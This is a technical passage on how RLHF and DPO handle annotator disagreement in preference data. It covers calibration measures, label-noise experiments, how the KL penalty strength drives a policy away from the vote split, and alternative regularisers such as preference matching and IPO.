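In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) describe a problem with applying the measure to preference data. Datasets list the winner first, and if the researcher uses the model's probability for the winner as its confidence, every prediction above one half counts as correct by definition. They enter each pair twice, once in each order, so that the model's probabilities cover the whole range from 0 to 1 and half of the outcomes are wins.

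They also note that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always predicting the average outcome, which is 0.5 when every pair is entered in both orders. A low ECE by itself is therefore not enough to show that a model is informative. Log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) don't have this weakness. On single labels, even a model that predicts the exact preference probability p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), or 0.21 on a 70/30 pair. Averaged over a dataset, this floor equals half the rate at which two raters disagree. With 70 percent agreement, it is 0.15 whether every pair splits 82/18 or some are unanimous and the rest even. The agreement rate therefore fixes the Brier floor exactly but only puts bounds on the accuracy ceiling.

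When several people have judged each pair, researchers can compare the model's probability with the fraction of votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* does this and calls the mean squared difference between the two a Brier score too, so reported Brier scores aren't always comparable. The vote fractions also have sampling error. For a 70/30 pair, the root-mean-square error is about 20 percentage points with five votes and about 14 with ten. Unlike ECE, this comparison would reveal the error of a model that gives 0.7 to every pair in a mixture of 90/10 and 50/50 pairs.

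### Reversing 30 percent of the labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of random labelling errors by reversing 30 percent of the training labels in four public datasets. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each dataset. Across the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, models trained on the altered labels were 78.9 to 95.4 percent as accurate on evaluation data as those trained on the original labels. They conclude that all four datasets are fairly robust to such errors.

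Flipping 30 percent of labels turns a unanimous pair into a 70/30 pair and a 70/30 pair into a 58/42 pair, but it does not change which response is ahead. With enough data, the model should therefore still pick the same winners, but with less confidence. Shen and colleagues did find that, as they reversed more labels, the models' probabilities moved towards 0.5.

However, the share of accuracy retained understates the loss, because random guessing is right half the time. A model that starts at 70 percent accuracy would "retain" 71 percent of it by guessing. If it retains 95 percent, its accuracy falls only slightly, to 66.5 percent. If it retains 78.9 percent, its accuracy falls to about 55 percent, and it loses about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF retained 78.9 percent. Random label errors therefore reduce accuracy much more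 for some combinations of model and data than for others.

The most surprising result is that calibration improved when 30 percent of UltraFeedback's labels were reversed, with the ECE falling from 0.183 to 0.086. The test pairs came from the benchmark RewardBench, not from held-out UltraFeedback data. The fall suggests that the original model was overconfident on the benchmark, and that the flips pulled its probabilities down towards its actual success rate there. Dividing every reward gap by a suitable constant would also have lowered them, without harming any labels. If half of the labels were reversed, the model would answer close to 0.5 everywhere and its ECE would approach zero, for the trivial reason that Shen and colleagues point out. The result therefore doesn't show that the model got closer to the true preference probabilities of UltraFeedback's pairs.

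Probabilities collapsed towards 0.5 faster for models trained on HH-RLHF than for models trained on most of the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more wrong labels to begin with. But they also found far more pairs of similar responses in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, which supports another explanation. People may be evenly divided over two similar responses without anyone making a mistake, and a model trained on such pairs would start out less confident too.

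### One label on each of 50,000 prompts, or ten on each of 5,000

A developer with money for 50,000 judgments can collect one on each of 50,000 pairs or ten on each of 5,000. Those who read disagreement as error have usually favoured repeated labels, because a majority vote of ten cancels most mistakes. Repeated labels are also useful under the probability reading, because ten votes directly estimate the proportion of annotators who prefer each response. But a model can also estimate these proportions from single labels on similar pairs, and single labels cover ten times as many prompts.

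*Judging with Confidence* compared the two plans by training two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to judge pairs and state a probability. With ten labels per prompt, the models learned to reproduce the fraction of votes through supervised fine-tuning. With one label per prompt, they were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how close the stated probability was to the label. The test set had 1,000 prompts with ten labels each.

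| Model | Training | Mean squared error | ECE | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 prompts, ten labels each | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| | 50,000 prompts, one label each, squared-error reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |
| | 50,000 prompts, one label each, log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,000 prompts, ten labels each | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6% |
| | 50,000 prompts, one label each, squared-error reward | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% |
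| | 50,000 prompts, one label each, log reward | 0.119 | 0.147 | 82.4% |

With the squared-error reward, one label per prompt did better than ten on every measure, which the paper attributes to the greater variety of prompts. With the log reward, much of that advantage disappeared, and for Qwen one label per prompt did slightly worse than ten. The two labelling plans also used different training methods, so the experiment can't separate the effect of spreading out the labels from the effect of reinforcement learning. A cleaner test would use the same training method for both.

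Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, produced the labels while playing randomly chosen personas. The paper also tested its judges on human data, where the Gemma model trained with the squared-error reward agreed with the majority of three experts on 73.2 percent of pairs. But agreement with a majority can't show whether the model's probabilities match how people divide. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the proportions of a simulated population from single labels.

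The best Gemma judge has an ECE of about 9 points, but its mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 28 points on individual pairs. Sampling error in the ten votes can explain only a small part of that miss, which is still at least 23 points after allowing for it. When this judge gives a response a 0.7 chance of being preferred, the labels favor that response roughly 70 percent of the time on average, but the true figure for a particular pair could easily be 0.5 or 0.9.

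Temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by one constant chosen on separate data, did almost as well on calibration with much less compute. It gave the untrained Gemma judge an ECE of 0.083, slightly lower than that of any trained version, but the mean squared error was higher than with the squared-error reward, and agreement stayed at 80.7 percent. Scaling by one constant can correct the judge's general level of confidence, but it can't improve the judge's ability to identify which pairs people disagree on.

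*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar finding with human ratings of cyberbullying severity, using five ratings per comment. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the annotators' actual distribution, where sampling error alone would account for 0.069. Adjusting the tested systems' outputs with a map fitted to the annotators' distributions lowered the score to about 0.14, removing roughly two thirds of the error beyond sampling error. A developer who has trained on majority votes, as the error reading recommends, may therefore be able to recover much of the disagreement later if someone kept the individual ratings for at least part of the data. These ratings were of single comments, so the result may not hold for pairs of responses.

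### Calibration on verified answers

Many benchmarks for reward models label responses by whether they solve a maths problem correctly or follow a checkable instruction, rather than by annotators' votes. Such a pair would get the same label every time, so the entropy floor is zero, and an ideal model would give the correct response a probability of 1. *Judging with Confidence* describes this as a preference distribution that has shrunk to a single point.

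A probability of 0.7 then describes the model's uncertainty about a fact, and 70 percent of the answers given that probability should be correct. Suppose that a hundred pairs resemble the seasons example, that people split 70/30 on each, and that the popular answer is correct on 95 of them. A model that gives the popular answer 0.7 every time matches the votes exactly but is 25 points underconfident on the benchmark. Raising the probability to 0.95 would calibrate the model on the benchmark but overstate the popular answer's share of the votes by 25 points. A benchmark of this kind will therefore penalise a reward model for representing disagreement accurately, which is justified on the error reading.

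*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration test of this kind on reward models listed for the benchmark RewardBench 2. Each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. The Plackett-Luce model converts a reward model's scores for the four responses into each response's probability of being the best. The researchers pooled these probabilities over all prompts and positions, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and compared the probabilities in each bin with the share of its responses that were correct. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several answers can be right.

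They also explain why a test on the best of four responses can't replace a test on pairs. A model that gets the probability of every complete ranking right also gets the pairs and the top choices right, but the reverse doesn't hold. In one of their examples, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but a model assigns probability 1/3 to one order, 1/3 to its exact reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model correctly predicts 50/50 for every pair, but its probability for every full ranking is wrong.

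Reward models with better calibration tended to rank higher on the benchmark. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small slip can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence is a weaker guide to correctness. Some link between calibration and accuracy is expected when the labels are verified, because a model that is always right and certain is perfect on both. When the labels are votes, a perfectly calibrated model can match only 70 percent of them.

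There is some doubt about the numbers because the formula printed for the test divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores, while Plackett-Luce requires the exponentials of the scores. Thies and colleagues use exponentials for the ranking models they trained themselves. With two responses, scores of 0.847 and 0 should give the first a probability of 70 percent, as should scores of 10.847 and 10. Without exponentials, the first pair gives 100 percent and the second gives 52. The printed formula may only be a notation error.

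Some researchers fit the scale of the scores to a benchmark before measuring calibration on it. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which converts the gap between two scores into a confidence with the formula σ(a · gap + b). It fits *a* and *b* on half of RM-Bench and measures ECE on the other half. A low ECE then shows that larger gaps go with more correct choices, but not that the original gaps were the right size.

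The same procedure could be used under either reading, depending on the labels it is fitted to. For the hundred pairs above, with a gap of 0.847 and *b* at zero, fitting to people's votes would give an *a* of 1 and a probability of 0.7, while fitting to verified answers would give an *a* of about 3.5 and a probability of 0.95. Only votes are available for the goldfish poem.

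## What the RLHF objective does with a 70 percent preference

Suppose a reward model fits the votes on the two goldfish poems perfectly and scores A 0.847 above B. How often a language model trained on that reward writes A depends mostly on how strongly the developer penalises the model for changing, and need not be seven times in ten.

### The objective and its optimum

RLHF trains the language model to maximise

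expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the trained model's probability distribution over responses, usually called its policy, and π_ref is the reference model's. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the responses *y* that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence, and is unrelated to the annotator ability that β stood for earlier.

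The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see where the formula comes from, take two responses that the reference model writes equally often, and let *t* be the trained model's probability of writing A. The objective is then

0.847t − β · [t ln(2t) + (1 − t) ln(2(1 − t))]

Its slope is 0.847 − β · ln(t / (1 − t)), which is zero when the log-odds of writing A equal 0.847 / β. The odds of writing A are then (7/3)^(1/β), which is the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result, for any reference model and any split of votes, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

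| β | Odds of A to B | Policy (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.53 | 60.4/39.6 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 70/30 |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 84.5/15.5 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 98.6/1.4 |
| 0.1 | 4,784 | 99.98/0.02 |
| 0 (no penalty) | no limit | always A |

The policy reproduces the 70/30 vote split only when β = 1. Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1, so a calibrated reward normally leads to a policy that is far from calibrated. The penalty is too small to prevent this. Going from 50/50 to always writing A raises the expected reward by 0.424 and the divergence by ln 2, or 0.693. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that divergence is only 0.069.

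The same happens with more than two responses. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers get 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent. If those are the Plackett-Luce probabilities and the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the leading answer's share rises to 81 percent at β = 0.5 and 99.996 percent at β = 0.1.

A developer can therefore interpret annotator disagreement as a preference probability when training the reward model and still end up with a language model that hardly ever writes the minority's choice. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses this interpretation, treating labels as samples from a population's preferences, and then gives the same RLHF objective as the classical way to train a policy.

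### Training that stops early

Real training may stop well before the optimum. In the simplest idealisation, with no KL penalty, each response's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. The log-odds of A increase by 0.847 per unit of training time. After one unit the policy is 70/30, and after ten it is 99.98/0.02. Stopping after *t* units gives the same policy as training to the optimum with β = 1/t.

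*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of steady growth to argue that maximising expected reward is itself the cause of collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it. An experimental result in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is consistent with this. The variety of a model's outputs kept declining without a penalty, while adding one preserved some of the variety but lowered training accuracy.

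Researchers disagree over whether the penalty prevents collapse, but much of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the model can't collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a weak penalty the target itself tends to concentrate its probability. At β = 0.1, the model writes B about once in 4,800 attempts, which satisfies the theorem even though few users would ever see B.

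### The same pair after correcting for errors

With a flip rate of 10 percent, the corrected preference probability is 0.75 and the reward gap is 1.099. The policy then splits 75/25 between A and B at β = 1, 90/10 at β = 0.5 and 99.998/0.002 at β = 0.1. At the values of β that developers use, the correction has almost no effect on this pair. If all the disagreement is labelling error, the gap has no limit and the model should always write A, which is practically what it already does at those values.

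The readings differ more on other pairs. This table shows how much training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more popular response:

| Recorded split | Corrected split | Multiplier without correction | Multiplier with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 52.5/47.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 60/40 | 62.5/37.5 | 58 | 165 |
| 70/30 | 75/25 | 4,784 | 59,049 |
| 85/15 | 93.75/6.25 | 34 million | 577 billion |

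If the reference model writes both responses equally often, the correction makes a visible difference only on contested pairs. A 52/48 split becomes a 69/31 policy without the correction and a 73/27 policy with it. On clear pairs, both policies write the preferred response close to 100 percent of the time.

The multipliers for clear pairs matter when the reference model strongly favours the less popular response. Suppose it writes B 10,000 times as often as A. On a 70/30 pair, the trained model then writes A 32 percent of the time without the correction and 86 percent with it, so the choice between the two readings determines which response users will usually see. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.13 would cancel the correction on 70/30 pairs but not on all pairs, because the correction widens the reward gap by 25 percent on a 52/48 pair and by 56 percent on an 85/15 pair.

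Odds of 10,000 to 1 aren't unusual for whole responses. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response 14 tokens longer is about 16,000 times less likely.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that this is a fault in the method. Earlier research had found that language models often put more than 99 percent of their probability on the dominant opinion, and many people blamed poor reward models. The paper shows that the bias would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly.

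Their argument is mostly about the reference model. At β = 1, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds of the votes. The policy matches the votes only if the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, which no real language model does. If the reference model splits 90/10 in favour of B, a 70/30 preference for A produces a policy that writes A only 21 percent of the time. When the reference model gives one response nearly all the probability, the trained model does too, whatever the votes were. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

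They checked how often it might happen by generating two responses to each prompt in a dataset. The reference model's relative probabilities for the two were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more spread out. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length. They think stopping training early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the target is biased too. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with other measures in the same family doesn't help either, since the reference model's odds still multiply the result.

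Their paper discusses small values of β only in an appendix, where they note that at β = 0.1 any preference above 70 percent produces a policy that chooses the preferred response more than 99 percent of the time. They argue that this may be tolerable because the objective depends on the reward divided by β, so β can correct the scale of the rewards if training got it wrong. But at β = 0.1 this works only if the true reward gaps are ten times the learned ones, and reward models that overfit tend to have gaps that are too large.

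*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists both a missing penalty and an excessive one as causes of collapse. Without a penalty, the model settles on the highest-reward response, while a very strong penalty preserves whatever narrow habits the reference model had.

### A regulariser that reproduces the votes

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the penalty with a bonus for variety. The model maximises the expected value of r(y) − ln π(y), and the average of −ln π(y) is the entropy of the policy. For our pair, the objective becomes

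0.847t − t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t)

This objective equals 0.847 if the model always writes A, 1.117 at 50/50 and 1.204 at 70/30, which is the maximum. With any number of responses, the optimal policy gives each one its Plackett-Luce probability of being chosen as the best. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. They prove that no other regulariser in the class they consider achieves it, except versions that add terms that don't affect the optimum.

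The ordinary Kullback-Leibler penalty already contains an entropy bonus. It splits into the policy's entropy and a term that rewards responses with high probability under the reference model, both multiplied by β. Preference matching raises the weight on entropy to 1 and drops the reference-model term.

Dropping the reference model causes trouble because it keeps the text readable. The language model OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. One sensible ten-token answer would need a score about 108 higher than the nonsense to hold half of the probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B without the reference model, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. One response from the larger Llama-2-7B was little more than the word "thank" repeated.

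They therefore used a conditional version in their main experiments. It applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and the usual penalty elsewhere. They admit that this way of deciding what counts as natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

To measure the result, they generated two responses to each test prompt, worked out the language model's relative probabilities for the two, and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reward model's probabilities. A score of zero would mean a perfect match. These are the averages, with the best of three thresholds in the last column:

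| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Conditional preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The abstract reports improvements of 29 percent for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. The two figures come from different values of β, which changes the target because Xiao and colleagues divide the learned reward by β before using it. At β = 0.1, a pair with a learned gap of 0.847 has a target of 99.98/0.02, so the OPT figure shows a closer match to much sharper preferences than the reward model learned. Only the rows with β = 1 test whether the policy reproduces the reward model's own probabilities.

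Even in those rows the match is poor. A model that always wrote A on a 70/30 pair would have a divergence of 0.357, well below 1.57. The test pairs weren't all 70/30, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the trained models still often favoured responses that the reward model scored much lower. At β = 1, the method also lengthened Llama's average response from 108 to 254 tokens and lowered its measured entropy from 1.05 to 0.79, although the bonus is meant to increase variety. The experiment did not compare the policies with actual people's votes.

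### Later attempts

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weight entropy (α) and closeness to the reference (β) separately. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α), where *p* is the share of votes for the response. With α = 1 and a neutral reference model, the policy is 70/30 for any β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a reference model that makes B 10,000 times as likely as A multiplies the odds of B by only 2.5.

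Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with different values of α. Higher values made its responses more varied and reduced quality less than the usual method, sampling at a higher temperature. But the best results came from values between the standard setting and α = 1, where the policy would have been proportional to the votes. They suspect that noisy labels are one reason, since overweighting the majority cancels some random errors, as a majority vote does.

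A second group of proposals changes how rewards enter the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* divides each response's reward by its probability, so that the model produces each response with probability proportional to its reward. The method is awkward to use with Bradley-Terry scores, because adding the same constant to every score would change the policy. It would reproduce the 70–30 split in votes if the developer used the worths, 7 and 3, as rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which sets a target distribution with several peaks and trains the model towards it directly.

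Their work also exposes a problem for the error reading. If every correct answer gets the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers at any β, so a correct but unusual solution stays unusual. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that real networks, which may be unable to represent that optimum, will lose variety when β is small enough. Even a slight advantage in the share of correct answers then outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours whichever narrow policy makes the fewest mistakes.

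Nash learning from human feedback avoids reward scores altogether. It looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a majority of comparisons, so on our pair it always writes A, because A beats B. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, explain that the method mixes responses only when none beats all the others, as in a cycle. They also show that no smooth, learnable transformation of the preference probabilities can make this kind of game reproduce the votes in general.

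In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the probability of each response to reflect the share of people who like it best. They prove that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this exactly. Suppose half of all people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody likes B best. If all six rankings are equally common, every pair again splits 50/50, but a third of people like B best. A model trained with Xiao and colleagues' method would produce B a third of the time in both cases. This problem doesn't arise with only two responses, because the share of votes for each response is then the share of people who like it best.

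### Is matching the votes desirable?

If the person reading the poem comes from the same pool as the raters, a model that always writes A gives readers the response they prefer 70 percent of the time. A model that matches the votes, writing A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, does so with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. Moving probability from B to A always raises this figure, so if each reader gets a single response, always writing A pleases the most readers.

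Matching does better if readers can ask again. Suppose 70 readers in a hundred always prefer A and 30 always prefer B. These are the shares of readers who have seen the poem they prefer:

| Responses requested | Always A | Matching the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% |
| 5 | 70% | 95% |

A model that always writes A never gives the 30 who like B what they want, but drawing at random is a crude way to serve them. Writing A first and B second would satisfy everyone by the second attempt, and asking the user whether the poem should rhyme might do so on the first.

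Kim and colleagues also argue that proportional output is more stable. Without a penalty, RLHF trains the model to always produce a response that 50.1 percent of people prefer, and to switch entirely to the other one if a few people change their minds. A small group can therefore gain a great deal by misreporting its preferences. Under exact matching, a shift of 0.2 percentage points in the votes changes how often the model produces each response by the same amount.

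Slocum and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two synonyms without a strong preference. No one would call either choice a mistake, and few would say it expresses a value. If 52 percent of judgments happen to favour one word, a model trained at β = 0.01 would use it 99.97 percent of the time, which would make everyone's prose more alike across millions of documents.

The case for matching is much weaker when the votes for B are errors. On the seasons question, a model that matched the votes would attribute the seasons to the Earth's distance from the Sun in 30 percent of its answers. A small β seems sensible here, and there is a statistical argument for it. Suppose that one answer is right and that each rater independently picks it 70 percent of the time. If the two answers were equally plausible beforehand, each vote in A's lead multiplies the odds that A is right by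 7/3. After a vote of 17 to 7, a lead of ten, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784 to 1, which are also the odds that the policy gives A over B at β = 0.1.

Always giving the majority's answer produces more correct answers than matching the 70 percent preference, as long as the majority is right more than half of the time. If the majority is right on 95 percent of such questions, a model that always gives its answer is correct on 95 percent of them, and a matching model is correct on 68 percent. The matching model does better only on questions where the majority is wrong, because it still gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the other model never does.

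Minority approaches can be worth keeping even when there is a single right answer, if someone can check the attempts. Slocum and colleagues tested this on maths problems. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems, and the more varied models did worse with only one attempt. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, the varied models solved 10 percent more than the standard one.

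When a split contains both preferences and errors, the flip rate matters again under matching. With a 10 percent flip rate, the model should write B 25 percent of the time instead of 30. A developer who trains at β = 0.1 can ignore that difference, since B almost disappears either way, but one who wants proportional output has to estimate the flip rate. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion, so somebody would have to identify those prompts first.

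## What DPO and its variants do with a 70 percent preference

If labels are split 70/30, DPO should reach the same policy as RLHF, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of writing A by 4,784. Most pairs have only one label, though, which has a different effect. Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss to handle disagreement, some of which raise the target for a 70/30 pair while others lower it.

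### Substituting the policy for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best RLHF policy, π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z, and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Computing Z would mean adding up a term for every response the model could write. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels:

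r_A − r_B = β · M, where M = ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B) / π_ref(B))

M is the log-ratio margin. It is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of A over B. It starts at zero, and a margin of 2 means that the odds have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. With β · M in place of the reward gap, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes p = σ(β · M), and the DPO loss on a label for A is

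L = −ln σ(β · M)

When a label favours B, the sign of M changes. This is the same log loss used to train reward models, but the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. When 70 percent of labels favour A, the loss is lowest where σ(β · M) = 0.7, which gives a margin M of 0.847/β. At β = 0.1 the margin is 8.47, and e^8.47 is about 4,784.

A DPO model thus gives two probabilities for the same pair. Its estimate of how often people prefer A is σ(β · M), which is 0.7. The probability that it writes A rather than B also depends on the reference model, and is 99.98 percent if that model is neutral.

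Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution does not restrict the preference probabilities a Bradley-Terry model can represent. Under mild assumptions, every set of scores corresponds to some policy, up to an added constant for each prompt. The same substitution works in the Plackett-Luce model, so DPO can also train on rankings.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so it doesn't determine how probable each response is. Suppose the reference model writes A and B with probability 0.2 each, and training lowers A to 0.002 and B to 0.0000004. The margin is about 8.5, so the loss is almost at its minimum, but the model now writes something else nearly every time. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that controlling the ratio doesn't keep each response's probability close to the reference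 model's.

### Do DPO and RLHF have the same optimum?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference model is not too strongly set against the response people prefer. Their condition for a pair in which people prefer A is

ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) > −(r_A − r_B) / β

For a 70/30 pair at β = 0.1, the right-hand side is −8.47. The condition fails if the reference model writes B more than 4,784 times as often as A. It fails in the earlier example with odds of 10,000 to 1, where the best RLHF policy writes A only 32 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues say that in such cases DPO rewards progress relative to the reference model, so its loss can fall while the model still writes B more often than A.

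The substitution doesn't need this condition, because Z cancels regardless of which response the reference model prefers. If the labels come in a 70/30 proportion, DPO also stops at a margin of 8.47 and writes A 32 percent of the time. The condition determines when the optimum shared by both methods favours the more popular response. This is weaker than the theorem's claim that the objectives are equivalent if and only if the condition holds.

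Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO's gradient fades before the model switches to the preferred response. The weight on a label for A is σ(−β · M), which is 0.5 at the start of training. If the reference model makes B 10,000 times as likely as A and β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.28 when A and B become equally likely, so training slows but doesn't stall. If the reference model made B e⁵⁰ times as likely as A, which can happen with long responses, the weight would be 0.007 at that point.

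Their remedy adds a constraint that pushes the recorded winner's probability above the loser's. This helps with reference models that are biased against good answers. But if the only label on a pair is one of the 30 for B, the constraint pushes B's probability above A's.

Less controversially, the Bradley-Terry formula also has to fit the preferences, the language model has to be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training has to reach it. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a DPO model's implicit reward generalised worse to unfamiliar data than a separate reward model did. RLHF also scores new responses during training, while DPO learns only from responses that someone has compared.

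### β also contains the noise scale

The derivation set the noise scale of the raters' impressions to 1. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, keeps it as a separate quantity. If λ is the strength of the RLHF penalty and *s* is the noise scale, then

p = σ(λ · M / s), so β = λ / s

The labels don't identify λ and *s* separately. A β of 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a penalty of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2.

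This matters when the raters change. In the earlier example, giving the raters twice as long to judge halves the noise and moves the split from 70/30 to 84.5/15.5. If the developer leaves β at 0.1, the best margin doubles from 8.47 to 16.9, even though nobody values the two texts any differently. To keep the penalty λ at 0.1, the developer would have to raise β to 0.2, and the margin would then stay at 8.47. Someone who treats the noise as error in measuring a fixed value should therefore raise β when the raters become more careful. On the strict probability reading, 84.5 percent is the new preference, so there is no reason to change β.

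β has a further effect in practice, because it multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. In theory, a smaller β should let the policy move further from the reference model. The divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest values the policy hardly moved, because the gradients were too weak. Optimisers that adapt their step size hide part of this effect.

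Policies with equal losses can also be very different, since the loss depends only on the product β · M. An estimated preference of 0.7 corresponds to a margin M of 84.7 at β = 0.01 and 42.4 at β = 0.02. In one comparison on UltraFeedback, two runs with these values of β had nearly identical validation losses, but their divergence from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov suggests dividing the loss by β, which doesn't change the optimum and makes runs easier to compare. A good validation loss may mean that the model estimates human preference accurately, but it doesn't show how often the model writes each response.

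### One hard label has no best margin

On a single hard label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network that memorises its labels keeps widening the margin, as a reward model does. If 70 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B, that label will favour B 30 percent of the time, and the network will then widen the margin in B's favour. Collecting a few more labels only partly helps, because three labels will all agree 37 percent of the time, and the margin that minimises the loss is then still infinite.

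Azar, Rowland and colleagues made this objection to DPO in 2023. Changing β does not help, because an infinite reward gap divided by any β is still infinite. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts the argument, the separate reward model in RLHF was an important source of regularisation, and without it DPO can drift towards always giving the same response. A reward model can also memorise labels, but if its scores stay finite, the penalty still restrains the policy.

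Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) instead. IPO maximises the chance that people prefer the model's response to one from a fixed comparison model, minus τ times the divergence from the reference model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as ordinary RLHF with a different reward, the response's average chance of winning that comparison. Suppose the comparison model produces A and B equally often. A wins half the time against another copy of A and 70 percent of the time against B, so its reward is 0.6. B's reward is the average of 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.4. The gap of 0.2 is the same for any mix of A and B.

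As in RLHF, the best margin is the reward gap divided by the penalty strength τ, which gives 0.2/τ. At τ = 0.1 the margin is 2, so training multiplies the odds of A by 7.4. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained policy produces A 88 percent of the time.

The loss that gets there is a squared error. For a label in favour of A, it is

(M − 1 / (2τ))²

At τ = 0.1, each label for A pulls the margin towards 5 and each label for B towards −5. Squared error is lowest at the average of these targets, which is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 when 70 percent of the labels favour A. If a pair has only one label, its margin stops at 5 or −5.

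| Split of labels | DPO margin, β = 0.1 | IPO margin, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 70/30 | 8.47 | 2 |
| 90/10 | 21.97 | 4 |
| 99/1 | 45.95 | 4.9 |
| 100/0 | no limit | 5 |

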